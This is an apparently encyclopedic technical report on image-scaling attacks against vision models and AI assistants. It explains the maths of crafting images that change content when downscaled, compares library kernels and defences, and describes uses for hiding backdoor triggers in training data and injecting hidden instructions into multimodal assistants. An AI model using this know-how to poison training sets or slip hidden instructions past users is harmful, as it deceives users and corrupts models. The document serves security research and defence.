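# Image-scaling attacks and other attacks on the preprocessing of deployed vision systems

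## What happens to an image before a model sees it

An image-scaling attack uses an image whose apparent content changes when a computer vision system shrinks it. A person who opens the file might see a sheep, while the model receives a picture of a wolf. Security researchers also call this a camouflage attack. It belongs to a wider group of attacks on the preprocessing pipeline, the fixed steps (decoding, colour conversion, resizing, cropping, normalising) that turn an image file into a model's input. Image classifiers, content filters and AI assistants that accept pictures all have such a pipeline, and their users seldom know which steps it contains.

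### From the file to the model's input

Before ResNet-50, a common image classifier, can process a 4,000 by 3,000 pixel photograph saved as a JPEG, software must decode the file. JPEG stores rounded frequency components rather than a grid of pixels, and decoding turns these back into pixel values. JPEG files also usually store brightness separately from colour, whereas most networks take red, green and blue values for each pixel, so the software must convert the colour format too. In many programs, a single call to an imaging library both decodes the file and converts the colour format.

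Software libraries differ in how they decode and resize images. In *SysNoise* (2023), researchers at SenseTime, Yale University and Beihang University decoded images with four common packages and got different pixel values from the same file, partly because some packages use a faster, less exact version of the decoding transform. They also compared eleven resizing methods. Combined with other mismatches later in the pipeline, such differences between the training and deployed systems lowered classifier accuracy by up to 9.97 percentage points, with no attacker involved.

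Resizing comes next and changes the photograph most. The *resnet50* documentation for PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, lists two steps. The image is resized to 256 with bilinear interpolation, which makes each new pixel a weighted average of neighbouring old ones, and then a central square of 224 by 224 is cut out. PyTorch applies the 256 to the shorter side, so the photograph becomes 341 by 256 pixels. The scaling ratio, written β, is the side length of the original divided by that of the scaled image. Here it is 3,000/256, or about 11.7, so each new pixel corresponds to a block of about 137 old ones. The crop then removes 16 rows each from the top and bottom and 58 or 59 columns from each side, leaving 50,176 pixels, down from twelve million in the original.

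Normalising is the last step. The software divides every value by 255, subtracts a fixed mean and divides by a fixed standard deviation (0.485 and 0.229 for red), so a red value of 128 becomes roughly 0.07. This changes the numbers but not what the picture shows. The details of the earlier steps matter more to an attacker. PyTorch resizes to 232 instead of 256 for a newer set of trained weights for the same network, and an image crafted for one size would not come out as intended at the other. Some applications also crop, filter or rotate an image before resizing it. *Seeing is Not Believing* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) points out that an attacker must then know those steps too, and can often compensate by applying their inverse to the crafted file.

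### Why models need fixed or bounded sizes

In older networks, the architecture determines the input size. *Spatial Pyramid Pooling in Deep Convolutional Networks for Visual Recognition* (2014) attributes this constraint to the fully connected layers at the end of a convolutional network. Convolutional layers slide small filters over an image and work at any size, but a fully connected layer has one weight for each incoming value, so the number of values is fixed. VGG19 takes 224 by 224 pixels, and Inception V3 and V4 take 299 by 299. ResNet also takes 224 by 224, though for ResNet-50 this is closer to a training convention, since PyTorch lists a minimum input of one pixel by one. Fixed sizes simplify design and training, and all nine models that Xiao and colleagues examined in 2019 used them.

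Images may still need resizing even when the camera's resolution is constant. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2017) noted in *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* that NVIDIA's sample self-driving models took frames of 200 by 66 pixels, while NVIDIA's recommended cameras mostly produced frames of 1,928 by 1,208. A developer who used such a model with one of these cameras had to shrink every frame by a factor of about 10 in width and 18 in height.

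Current AI assistants mostly set upper bounds instead. According to Anthropic's *Vision* guide, Claude models from version 4.7 on accept up to 2,576 pixels on the long edge and the others up to 1,568, with a further cap on the number of 28-by-28-pixel patches to limit the cost of each image. The service shrinks larger images unless the developer asks for an error. An image of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels is reduced to 2,576 by 1,449 on the newer models, a ratio of about 1.5, and to 1,456 by 819 on the rest, a ratio of about 2.6. OpenAI's limits depend on the model and on a "detail" setting. For GPT-6 Astra, the low setting fits every image within 512 by 512 pixels. The default leaves an image at its original size up to 65,535 pixels a side, and rejects it if it then needs more than 30,000 patches of 32 by 32 pixels. The photograph above would pass the default unshrunk, but the low setting would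 shrink it by a ratio of 7.8. The same service may therefore be vulnerable to a scaling attack or not, depending on a parameter that the end user doesn't see.

Users also don't normally see the shrunken image, which usually exists only in memory between function calls. The security company Trail of Bits reported in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) that Google's command-line tool for its Gemini models gave no preview of an uploaded image, and that Vertex AI Studio, Google's development console, displayed the full-size version instead of the one the model received. Operators of public services often leave the pipeline undocumented, although *Steal the Patch Size* (2026) describes a way to infer from ordinary queries whether a service resizes images to a fixed or a variable size. Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues observe in *Certified Interface Aliases* (2026)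 that even annotators establish the correct answer from the full-resolution image, while the model works from preprocessed data.

### Four images and two objectives

In 2019, Xiao and colleagues defined the four images involved in an attack, and later work uses the same letters for them. The attack image has the same dimensions as the source image, and the output image has the same dimensions as the target image.

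| Symbol | Name | Size | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | Source image | m × n | What people should see |
| T | Target image | m′ × n′ | What the model should see |
| A | Attack image | m × n | The crafted file |
| D | Output image | m′ × n′ | The result of downscaling A |

In their main example, S was a 672-by-224-pixel picture of a sheep and T was a 224-by-224-pixel picture of a wolf. When the resizing function in Caffe, a deep-learning framework, shrank the crafted sheep image, it produced the wolf image, which the classifier GoogLeNet labelled "White Wolf". The resizing reduced one dimension by a factor of 3 and left the other unchanged.

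An attacker has two objectives, which Quiring, Klein and colleagues, in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, set out formally. Downscaling A must yield something very close to T, and A must still look like S to a person. If Δ stands for the changes to the source, so that A = S + Δ, the attacker solves:

minimise ‖Δ‖₂² subject to ‖scale(S + Δ) − T‖∞ ≤ ε

The attacker looks for the smallest total change to the source S that keeps every output pixel within a tolerance ε of the target T. Every pixel of A must also stay within the range that the file format allows, usually 0 to 255. If A didn't have to resemble S, the problem would be trivial, since the attacker could paste the wolf over the sheep. In a weaker form of the attack, the output must still match T but A may be a meaningless pattern, which a person would easily notice.

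The problem has solutions because shrinking an image discards information, so many different files produce the same output. The 2017 preprint gives the example of the simplest resizing method, which copies one pixel from each block. When a 4-by-4 image becomes 2 by 2, the result depends on only four pixels, and the attacker can fill the other twelve with anything. Cakiroglu and colleagues use the same loss to construct pairs of images that differ visibly and have different correct answers to the same question, but reach the model as bit-identical data.

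A program can test the first objective quickly by comparing D with T or running a classifier on D. The second objective, that A passes for S, depends on human perception, so researchers need either volunteers or a numerical measure that stands in for them. Some recent work avoids this second test. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) count a text as hidden when a vision-language model (a model that takes both images and text) fails to recover it at full size, and they explicitly do not claim that people would miss it.

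### How the attack differs from adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input with a small change computed to make a particular model err. A picture of a sheep still shows a sheep when it reaches the model, but the model misclassifies it. In an image-scaling attack, scaling turns the sheep into a wolf before the model receives the picture, and the model may correctly classify it as a wolf. Better training therefore cannot prevent the attack, which Quiring and colleagues argue would succeed even against a network immune to adversarial examples.

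An image-scaling attack also requires different knowledge. The attacker must know the resizing algorithm and the output size, but nothing about the model's weights, features or training data. Both are fairly easy to guess, because the common libraries offer only a handful of algorithms and popular models have well-known input sizes. However, an attack image works only on pipelines that resize the way its maker assumed. Two unrelated classifiers that use the same resizing function will both receive the wolf, but with a different function either may receive a slightly noisy sheep. *Steal the Patch Size* notes that an attacker can exploit this to target one service with an image that is harmless on another.

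Not every attack called an image-scaling attack fits this description. *Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) starts from random noise and adjusts it using the answers and confidence of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model. The procedure rewards a successful response and a small visible change, but it never requires the downscaled picture to match a chosen target. A success therefore does not show that resizing revealed hidden content, and the method is closer to an adversarial example than to the 2019 attack.

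### What attackers want, and how the attacks developed

The simplest aim of an attack is to change a prediction. An attacker could post a forbidden picture that has become a harmless one by the time an automated content filter analyzes it, or make a classifier report an object that is not there. Xiao and colleagues described the content moderation scenario in 2019, without evidence that anyone had carried it out.

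Image-scaling attacks can also hide manipulated training data from whoever inspects the data set. Quiring and Rieck (2020), in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, studied two versions. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a small pattern, such as a black square in one corner, to some training images so that the network learns to associate the pattern with a chosen class. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker blends a faint copy of one particular dog into many correctly labelled pictures of cats, and the network learns to call that dog a cat. Both manipulations normally leave visible traces, but with an image-scaling attack the square or the dog appears only after downscaling. *Decamouflage* (2020) gives an example from face recognition in which a contributed photograph looks like the system's administrator and bears the administrator's name. A human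 checker has no reason to reject it, but it shrinks to an image containing the backdoor trigger. In these cases the attacker must know how the victim will resize the training data, which is most plausible for an insider.

The newest aim of image-scaling attacks is to deliver hidden instructions to an assistant. This is a form of visual prompt injection, in which a multimodal model treats text or other content in an image as an instruction the user did not give. It is harder than changing a label, because the words must be legible after downscaling and the assistant must act on them. The possible harm is also larger, since an assistant may have access to a user's calendar or email.

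Image-scaling attacks date from a 2017 preprint by Qixue Xiao, Kang Li, Deyue Zhang and Yier Jin, which presented a handful of crafted images against three deep-learning frameworks and suggested limiting input sizes, choosing more robust resizing algorithms and checking for sudden changes in content. Two years later Xiao and a partly different group automated the creation of such images and deceived image services from Microsoft, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent. In 2020 Quiring and colleagues explained why the attack works and proposed defences that prevent it, Quiring and Rieck used it to hide poisoned training data, and *Decamouflage* presented a framework for detecting it. In August 2025 Trail of Bits used downscaled images to inject instructions into Gemini-based products and other assistants, and *Chameleon* followed in December. By November 2026 Zhao and colleagues were generating textured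 scenes with hidden text that vision-language models could recover after strong downscaling, though the effect weakened quickly at larger sizes.

Evidence about these attacks comes from several kinds of work. Mathematical analysis can show which pixels control the output of a resizing algorithm, and so when an attack is possible in principle. Inspecting imaging libraries shows which functions in use are vulnerable, and under which settings and versions. Laboratory tests measure how often attacks succeed, whether people notice them, and how well defences hold up against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack against it. Commercial services conceal their pipelines, so only testing a service can show whether an attack works on it, and the result holds only for the date of the test. Research on AI assistants must also determine whether a model that has read a hidden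 instruction will carry it out.

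## Mathematical analysis: how a few pixels can decide the scaled image

Common downscaling algorithms compute each pixel of the small image as a weighted average of pixels from the large one. They differ in how many pixels they average and how they weight them. Because the algorithms are public, an attacker can calculate both from a formula. The attacker therefore knows which pixels to change, and roughly how much the change will damage the picture, before sending anything to the target system.

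### Downscaling as a moving weighted average

It is enough to look at a single row, because the common libraries shrink an image horizontally first and then vertically. In the notation of Quiring and colleagues, a row s of n pixels becomes a row d of n′ pixels, and the scaling ratio β is n/n′. The algorithm has a weighting function w, the kernel. For each output pixel p it places the kernel at a position g(p) in the source row and adds up the weighted pixels underneath:

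d(p) = Σᵤ w(g(p) − u) · s(u), with g(p) = p · β

The kernel moves β pixels to the right for each new output pixel. Its width σ is the number of source pixels it spans. When β exceeds σ, the kernel skips some source pixels, which have no effect on the result.

Nearest-neighbour scaling has a kernel one pixel wide, so it copies the source pixel closest to g(p). The bilinear kernel is a triangle two pixels wide, falling from full weight at its centre to zero one pixel away. The bicubic kernel is a curve four pixels wide that dips slightly below zero towards its edges, so the outer pixels get negative weights. The area kernel is flat and β pixels wide, so each output pixel is the average of the block it replaces. Some libraries also stretch the bilinear and bicubic kernels in proportion to the scaling ratio β, a form of smoothing called antialiasing.

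Quiring and colleagues illustrate the fixed-width case with a row of nine pixels and a bilinear kernel. The first output pixel is the average of pixels 3 and 4. The second is a copy of pixel 7, because the kernel lands exactly on it. The other six pixels can have any value without changing the output.

In two dimensions, a pixel's weight is its horizontal weight times its vertical weight, so a bilinear kernel covers at most 2 × 2 = 4 pixels. Lohn (2020), in *Downscaling Attack and Defense*, checked this by shrinking a 100-by-100 image to 5 by 5 with one source pixel switched on at a time and recording the brightness of one output pixel. Only four source pixels in a block of 400 had any effect, and each contributed a quarter of its value. With antialiasing on, a much wider range of pixels contributed, each very little.

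### Sampling and aliasing

Leaving out pixels does no harm if the image has no fine detail. Under the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem, samples determine a signal if they come at least twice per cycle of its finest pattern. Shrinking an image by a factor of 8 keeps one sample for every eight pixels in each direction, so the smaller image can only represent patterns that repeat every 16 pixels or more in the original.

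A pattern too fine for the sampling to capture can come out as a false, coarser pattern, an effect called aliasing. Suppose an image has vertical stripes that repeat every 9 pixels, and a program keeps every eighth column. Each sample falls one pixel earlier in the cycle than the last, so the small image has broad stripes that repeat every 9 output pixels, equivalent to 72 pixels in the original. With the same sampling, stripes that alternate from one pixel to the next come out as a solid colour. Trail of Bits compares the sampler to a hand that grabs at a pattern too slowly, misses what passes between grabs, and ends up with a different pattern.

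One purpose of the kernel is to prevent aliasing by smoothing the image before sampling. But a bilinear kernel of fixed width averages only two neighbouring pixels, whatever the scaling ratio, so at a ratio of 8 the smoothing leaves most of the fine detail in place.

Quiring and colleagues interpret the image-scaling attack as targeted aliasing. The attacker adds a fine pattern whose spacing matches the sampling step exactly, so that the false coarse pattern created by aliasing is the target image. In *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) derive that these regularly spaced changes produce peaks in the image's frequency spectrum at multiples of the output size. For an image that shrinks to 224 pixels a side, the peaks lie 224 positions apart, and a defender who knows the output size can look for them there.

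### The share of pixels that counts

How many pixels does the attacker have to control? A row has n′ output pixels, and each depends on at most σ source pixels, so at most n′σ of the n source pixels matter. As a share of the row this is σ/β. The same holds vertically, and multiplying the two gives the bound of Quiring and colleagues on r, the share of the image's pixels that the algorithm considers:

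r ≤ σₕσᵥ / (βₕβᵥ)

The subscripts stand for horizontal and vertical. For an image scaled down from 1,792 by 1,792 pixels to 224 by 224, β is 8 in both directions. Nearest-neighbour scaling depends on 50,176 of the 3.2 million source pixels, which is 1/64, or 1.6%. Fixed-width bilinear scaling depends on at most 4/64, or 6.25%, and fixed-width bicubic scaling on at most 16/64, or 25%.

The two ratios need not be equal. Lohn hid a shark in a 3,744 by 6,660 pixel picture of a sloth, and the shark appeared when a bilinear function shrank the picture to 299 by 299. The ratios are 12.5 and 22.3, so the output depends on about 1.4% of the pixels. That left enough pixels for Lohn to hide a second image, a boat that appeared at 224 by 224. A few of the boat's pixels overlapped with the shark's and left faint marks on the shark's belly.

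An attacker who chooses the size of the source image also controls the scaling ratio β, and the share of source pixels that affect the scaled image is proportional to 1/β². The attacker normally cannot control the kernel width. Quiring and colleagues show the effect of kernel width by hiding a cat in another picture at a scaling ratio of 4. The cat was invisible with a kernel one pixel wide and became visible with a width of two. With a width of four, every pixel had to change, and the attack failed.

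However, the bound counts pixels without regard to their weight. The Lanczos kernel is eight pixels wide in some libraries, which brings the bound to 100% at a ratio of 8, even though nearly all of the weight lies on a few central pixels. The bound also exceeds 100% when neighbouring kernel windows overlap, which makes it uninformative.

### The attack as many small optimisation problems

Once the attacker knows which pixels count, they must choose values for them. As in the earlier formula, they look for the change Δ to the source S with the smallest sum of squares that brings every output pixel within ε of the target T and keeps every pixel of the attack image between 0 and 255. Each output pixel is a weighted sum of source pixels, so these conditions are linear apart from rounding. Minimizing a sum of squares under linear conditions is a quadratic program, and standard software can find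 its best solution. An attacker has no guarantee of finding the best adversarial example against a neural network, because the network is not linear.

The obstacle is size. For the image above, the program has 3.2 million unknowns in each colour channel, and Xiao and colleagues noted in 2019 that the computing effort grows at least with the square of the number of unknowns. They split the problem up, using the fact that libraries scale in one direction at a time. Scaling in both directions then amounts to two matrix multiplications. For an unaltered image,

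D = L · S · R

and for the attack image, S + Δ takes the place of S. The matrix L has m′ rows and m columns and shrinks the image vertically. R has n rows and n′ columns and shrinks it horizontally. Both contain only the kernel weights, so they depend on the algorithm and the image sizes and can serve for any number of attacks.

The attacker works through the scaling steps in reverse order. For a reduction from 1,792 to 224 pixels a side, the procedure is:

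1. Shrink S horizontally, which gives an intermediate image S′ = S · R of 1,792 rows and 224 columns.
2. For each of the 224 columns of S′, find the smallest change that makes L times the column match the same column of T. The new columns form an image A′.
3. For each of the 1,792 rows of S, find the smallest change that makes the row times R match the same row of A′. The new rows form the attack image A.
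4. Repeat this for the other colour channels.

This replaces one program of 3.2 million unknowns with 2,016 programs of 1,792 unknowns each. If the computation grows with the square of the number of unknowns, this reduces it by a factor of about 1,600. In return, Xiao and colleagues accept a slight loss of precision from rounding A′ to whole numbers and from the limits on pixel values and errors. Without the rounding and the limits, the procedure would give the same image as the single large program.

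The tolerance ε can be small. Xiao and colleagues used 1% of the pixel range, or about 2.5 brightness levels. Some columns and rows have no solution that close to the target, so Quiring and colleagues began with a tolerance of 1 level and raised it step by step, to at most 50, wherever the solver failed.

The analysis so far covers the strong form of the attack, in which the attacker chooses both S and T. In the weak form, the attacker chooses only T, enlarges it to the size of the attack image, and looks for the largest change, instead of the smallest, that still leaves the output within ε of T. Maximising a squared distance is harder than minimising it, because a solver can stop at a solution that is not the best one. Xiao and colleagues used a toolbox for convex-concave programs to handle this problem.

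### Recovering the weights

To set up these programs, the attacker needs L and R. The weights are in the source code of the open libraries, but extracting them by hand is tedious for large images. Xiao and colleagues instead recover L by scaling a test image of m by m pixels that is white along the diagonal and black everywhere else. Its matrix is 255 · I, where I is the identity matrix. Shrinking the image only vertically, to m′ rows, gives L · (255 · I) = 255 · L. Dividing by 255 yields L, and rescaling each row to sum to one reduces the rounding error. Shrinking an n-by-n image of the same kind horizontally yields R.

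An 8-bit image cannot hold negative values, so the negative weights of a bicubic kernel would appear as zero. The attacker can avoid this by using a floating-point image, or a grey background instead of a black one.

Xiao and colleagues give an example from the imaging library Pillow, whose bilinear kernel widens with the scaling ratio. When Pillow reduces four pixels to two, the source pixels have weights of 3/7, 3/7, 1/7 and 0 in the first output pixel and 0, 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7 in the second. Every source pixel affects the result, and the middle two affect both output pixels.

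None of this requires special expertise. A student group at University College London rebuilt the attack for a course from the published mathematics, without consulting the original code, as the group recounts in *Exploring an Attack on Image Scaling Algorithms* (Bentham's Gaze). Lohn's method is simpler because it involves no optimisation. It copies the value of each target pixel into all four source pixels that the bilinear kernel covers. Since the four are then equal, their weighted average is the target value whatever the weights. This changes the source image somewhat more than necessary, because the copying also removes any texture among those four pixels.

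### A row worked by hand

In this example, a scaler shrinks a row of eight pixels, all with the value 200, to two pixels. The scaling ratio is 4, and an unaltered row gives two outputs of 200. The attacker wants to change the first output to 40 and leave the second unchanged.

With fixed-width bilinear scaling, the kernel for the first output pixel is centered midway between pixels 2 and 3 and gives each a weight of one half, so their average must be 40. Setting both to 40 gives the smallest total squared change, 2 × 160² = 51,200. Setting pixel 2 to 0 and pixel 3 to 80 also gives the required average, but with a squared change of 200² + 120² = 54,400. Pixels 1 and 4 stay at 200.

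Area scaling averages the first four pixels, so these must add up to 160. The cheapest solution sets all four to 40.

| Scaling method | Altered row | Outputs | Sum of squared changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear, fixed width | 200, 40, 40, 200, 200, 200, 200, 200 | 40, 200 | 51,200 |
| Area | 40, 40, 40, 40, 200, 200, 200, 200 | 40, 200 | 102,400 |

Under area scaling, the attacker overwrites the source with the target. All four pixels must change, because with one left at 200 and the other three at 0, the average is still 50, which is too high. The difference between the two attacks is greater in two dimensions, where the bilinear attack changes 4 of the 16 pixels in a block and the attack on area scaling must change at least 13. The area-scaling attack does the least damage when it changes all 16.

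### What a hidden image costs

The worked row suggests a general formula for the damage to the source image. The derivation below is original to this report. It assumes that pixel values have no upper or lower limit, that β is the same in both directions and that the kernel windows of neighbouring outputs do not overlap.

Suppose the attacker wants to change one output pixel by d. If the source pixel i has weight wᵢ and changes by δᵢ, the changes must satisfy Σ wᵢδᵢ = d. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then sets a minimum for the sum of their squares:

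Σ δᵢ² ≥ d² / Σ wᵢ²

The attacker reaches this minimum by making each change proportional to the pixel's weight. Let ‖w‖² stand for the sum of the squared weights of the two-dimensional kernel. Since the windows do not overlap, the attacker can treat every output pixel separately, and there are β² source pixels for each of them. Changing every output by d therefore costs a mean squared error of

MSE = d² / (β²‖w‖²)

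If the outputs change by different amounts, d² becomes the average of the squared changes. A more familiar measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255²/MSE), which is higher when two images match more closely. Quiring and colleagues treat a PSNR above 25 dB as a strong match between the source and attack images, and count an attack as a failure if it is below 15 dB.

The formula gives these results for d = 100 and β = 8, with kernels centred midway between pixels. The last column shows the smallest ratio at which the attack reaches 25 dB with the same weights.

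| Scaling method | Pixels used | ‖w‖² | MSE | PSNR | Ratio for 25 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1.6% | 1 | 156 | 26 dB | about 7 |
| Bicubic, fixed width | 25% | 0.41 | 381 | 22 dB | about 11 |
| Bilinear, fixed width | 6.25% | 0.25 | 625 | 20 dB | about 14 |
| Area | 100% | 0.016 | 10,000 | 8 dB | none |

The bicubic row uses a common version of that kernel, with weights of −1/16, 9/16, 9/16 and −1/16 in each direction. It covers four times as many pixels as the bilinear kernel, yet the attack damages the source image less, because more of the weight sits on the central pixels and this concentration matters more than the number of pixels covered. In 2017, Xiao and colleagues recommended bicubic interpolation as less vulnerable than the frameworks' default algorithms, most of which were bilinear. By this measure, bicubic is more vulnerable than bilinear when the kernel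 width is fixed.

For any fixed kernel, doubling β cuts the mean squared error to a quarter and raises the PSNR by 6 dB, so an attacker can always improve the result with a larger source image. Area scaling prevents this because its β² equal weights make ‖w‖² equal to 1/β², so β cancels out and the mean squared error is d² however large the source is. No other kernel confined to its own block does better, because equal weights minimize ‖w‖². Quiring and colleagues reach much the same rule by a different route, describing an ideal robust algorithm as one that uses every pixel with equal weight.

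Overlapping windows can force the attack to change the image even more. For a bilinear kernel stretched to a width of twice the ratio, the same approach gives a mean squared error between d² and 9d² when β is large. The error is d² if all outputs change in the same direction, as when the whole picture gets darker, and 9d² if the changes alternate like a checkerboard, because neighbouring outputs then require opposite changes to the pixels they share.

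The formula agrees with the available measurements for area scaling, where Quiring and colleagues found average PSNR values of 8.6 and 6.7 dB for two kinds of attack. A PSNR of 8.6 dB corresponds to a typical change of about 95 brightness levels. They paired source and target photographs at random, so d = 100 seems realistic for an attacker who swaps one picture for an unrelated one.

### Why bilinear scaling can turn into nearest-neighbour

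The figures for bilinear and bicubic scaling hold when the kernel falls midway between two pixels. Whether it does depends on how the library calculates g(p). In OpenCV, with pixels numbered from 0, the formula is

g(p) = (p + 0.5) · β − 0.5

At a ratio of 8 the kernel lands between two pixels each time, at 3.5, 11.5, 19.5 and so on, while at a ratio of 7 it lands exactly on a pixel, at 3, 10, 17 and so on. The kernel lands exactly on a pixel at every odd whole-number ratio, because when β = 2z + 1 the formula reduces to (2z + 1)p + z, which is a whole number for every p.

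All source pixels then lie at whole-number distances from the centre of the kernel. The bilinear, bicubic and Lanczos kernels are zero at every such distance except 0, so one pixel gets all the weight. Bilinear scaling, for example, then gives the same result as nearest-neighbour scaling. In the version of TensorFlow that Quiring and colleagues examined, g(p) was p · β, so the effect also occurred at even whole-number ratios. Pillow avoids the effect for these three methods because its kernels stretch with the ratio, which moves their zeros outwards.

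An attacker who can choose the size of the source image can exploit this. Against OpenCV's bilinear function, a source of 1,568 by 1,568 pixels (a ratio of 7) works better than a larger one of 1,792 by 1,792 (a ratio of 8). For d = 100, the smaller source raises the PSNR from 20 to 25 dB. The attacker also does not need to know which of these algorithms the system uses, since they all give the same output. The sheep image that turned into a wolf had a suitable width, which shrank by a ratio of 3, so by OpenCV's formula the bilinear function in Caffe used only one column in three.

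### Changes that scaling erases

Area scaling makes it hard for an attacker to choose what the model receives, but the attacker can still change the original image without changing the scaled one. In the worked row, they could change the first four pixels to 250, 150, 250 and 150. A person might see stripes, but the average would still be 200.

Such patterns exist for every downscaling method of this kind because the matrix L has fewer rows than columns, so some non-zero patterns v satisfy L · v = 0. But real images have whole-number pixel values, and libraries often also do the scaling in whole-number arithmetic. Cakiroglu and colleagues proved that suitable whole-number patterns exist for every downscaler that uses this arithmetic, provided the image is wide enough.

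A pattern must also fit into an actual image, where a pixel can change by at most 255 levels. At a ratio of 2, the pattern (1, −1) disappears under area scaling and (1, −3, 3, −1) under bicubic scaling with antialiasing. Cakiroglu and colleagues multiplied the bicubic pattern by 20 to make it visible, which changed pixels by up to 60 levels. For Lanczos scaling at the same ratio, every such pattern in the interior of the image contains an entry of at least 63,150, so none is usable. At a ratio of 1.5, they ruled out usable patterns for bicubic, bilinear and Lanczos scaling. Calculating patterns with fractions and then rounding them did not work either, as about 1% of the output values still differed in 72 attempts.

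These results are consistent with the finding that area scaling resists image-scaling attacks. The attacker can add marks that people see and the model never receives, but cannot use this method to make a wolf appear in the model's input.

### Perception, brightness limits and unknown steps

Mean squared error and PSNR are poor guides to what people notice. A dark dot in every block of 64 pixels may be hard to see in grass or fur but obvious against a clear sky, even at the same PSNR. Xiao and colleagues describe the extreme case of a white source and a black target, where even a technically successful attack image has dark dots that are hard to miss. Viewing size also matters. Lohn points out that someone who knows about the attack can zoom in and find the repeating pattern.

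The formula for the smallest change also ignores the limits on pixel values. When the weights are positive and the windows are separate, the attacker can always reach the target within these limits by copying the target value into every pixel under the kernel. However, the limits can make the required change larger. Suppose two pixels of value 240 have weights of 3/4 and 1/4, and the output must fall to 20. Without the limits, the smallest change would lower the heavier pixel by 264, to below zero. The attacker has to stop at 0 and lower the other pixel more.

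When windows overlap, the limits on pixel values can rule out a target. In the Pillow example, where four pixels become two, a white output can't sit next to a black one, because the white output needs pixels 1 to 3 at 255 and the black one needs pixels 2 to 4 at 0. Sharp edges in the target image are therefore especially hard to reproduce when the library stretches its kernels.

The equations describe only the scaling step. Xiao and colleagues expect that cropping the image before scaling will usually ruin the attack, because it changes the scaling ratio or removes pixels that the target needs. After filtering, the target may still be recognisable under nearest-neighbour scaling, but probably not under bilinear or bicubic scaling, where the result depends on an exact balance between neighbouring pixels. Mirroring the image may not affect the attack if the scaling algorithm treats left and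 right alike. An attacker can compensate for some preprocessing steps by inverting them, but lossy compression has no exact inverse.

Even a slight error about the output size spoils the result. Shrinking Lohn's sloth picture to a size one pixel above or below 299 by 299 left traces of the shark only in the corners. This follows from the position formula. At 300 by 300 pixels, the kernel starts in almost the right place at each edge but drifts a little further with every output pixel. It has moved by two source pixels, the full width of each altered patch, after about 48 output pixels along the picture's shorter side and 27 along the longer one. Beyond that, it falls on pixels that still belong to the sloth.

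## Inspection of imaging libraries: which resizing functions are exposed

Anyone can check whether an open-source library's kernels are narrow enough for an image-scaling attack by reading its code. Quiring and colleagues did this in 2020 for OpenCV, Pillow and tf.image, TensorFlow's image module. Much other software depends on these three. For example, the deep-learning frameworks Caffe and DeepLearning4j used OpenCV for resizing, and PyTorch and Keras used Pillow.

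### Kernel widths in three libraries

The table gives the kernel widths that Quiring and colleagues found, in source pixels along one direction.

| Method | OpenCV 4.1 | TensorFlow 1.14 | Pillow 6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bilinear | 2 | 2 | 2β |
| Bicubic | 4 | 4 | 4β |
| Lanczos | 8 | not available | 6β |
| Area | β | β | β |

OpenCV and TensorFlow therefore skip pixels when the scaling ratio exceeds 2 for bilinear scaling or 4 for bicubic. The ratio of 11.7 in the earlier ResNet-50 example exceeds every fixed width in the table. Nearest-neighbour scaling skips pixels in all three libraries, while area scaling never does.

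Pillow's kernels are wide enough to overlap. At a ratio of 8, its bilinear kernel spans 16 pixels but moves only 8 at a time, so a typical source pixel contributes to two output pixels along each axis, or four in all. The total is 16 with bicubic scaling and 36 with Lanczos. Because an attacker must make larger changes when kernels overlap, Quiring and colleagues classed these kernels as robust, along with area scaling, and then attacked both in the laboratory.

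Results that Xiao and colleagues published in 2019 appear less favourable to Pillow. They reported successful attacks on nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic scaling in every framework they examined, including TensorFlow programs that used Pillow. But they counted an attack as successful if the output matched the target to within 1%, whether or not the attack image could pass for the source. Their table also has only one entry per method for all the packages used with TensorFlow, so it could not show a difference between Pillow's bilinear function and OpenCV's. They did not test area or Lanczos scaling because the algorithms were complex and deep-learning applications rarely used them.

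### Two functions called "bilinear"

The word "bilinear" means that the kernel is a triangle but doesn't specify its width. OpenCV and TensorFlow make the triangle two source pixels wide. Pillow makes it two output pixels wide, which is about 23 source pixels at a downscaling ratio of 11.7. At that ratio, OpenCV computes each output pixel from at most 4 source pixels, while Pillow uses roughly 550.

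Pillow's bilinear and bicubic filters originally used 2 by 2 and 4 by 4 source pixels at any scaling ratio, according to the release notes for Pillow *2.7.0*. That version, released around the start of 2015, replaced them with kernels that widen as the downscaling ratio grows. The developers made the change because they considered the old image quality unsatisfactory and close to that of nearest-neighbour scaling. The first paper on image-scaling attacks appeared almost three years later.

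The change covered only resizing. According to Pillow's current *Concepts* guide, bilinear interpolation uses every contributing pixel in the resize function, but only a 2 by 2 neighbourhood in other geometric transformations. A program that uses Pillow's bilinear filter to straighten and shrink a face in a single transformation could therefore still be exposed. OpenCV has a similar gap because its general remapping function does not support area scaling.

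### The same difference in the output images

*On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (Parmar, Zhang and Zhu, 2021) provides independent evidence about these functions from research on image generators. It investigates why scores for the same generator varied between software packages, and mentions scaling attacks only as the worst case of missing antialiasing. When Parmar, Zhang and Zhu shrank a picture of a circle by a factor of 8, Pillow's bilinear, bicubic and Lanczos functions gave smooth results. With default settings, the corresponding functions in OpenCV, TensorFlow and PyTorch gave jagged results resembling nearest-neighbour scaling.

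They also shrank the same photographs of faces from 1,024 to 299 pixels a side with different functions, and compared each set with the output of Pillow's bicubic function. They measured the difference with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the features that the Inception V3 network extracts from two sets of images and is zero for identical sets.

| Function | FID from Pillow bicubic | PSNR |
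|---|---|---|
| Pillow bilinear | 0.64 | 45.7 dB |
| TensorFlow bilinear | 4.34 | 37.7 dB |
| PyTorch bilinear | 4.36 | 37.7 dB |
| Nearest-neighbour | 7.43 | 35.2 dB |

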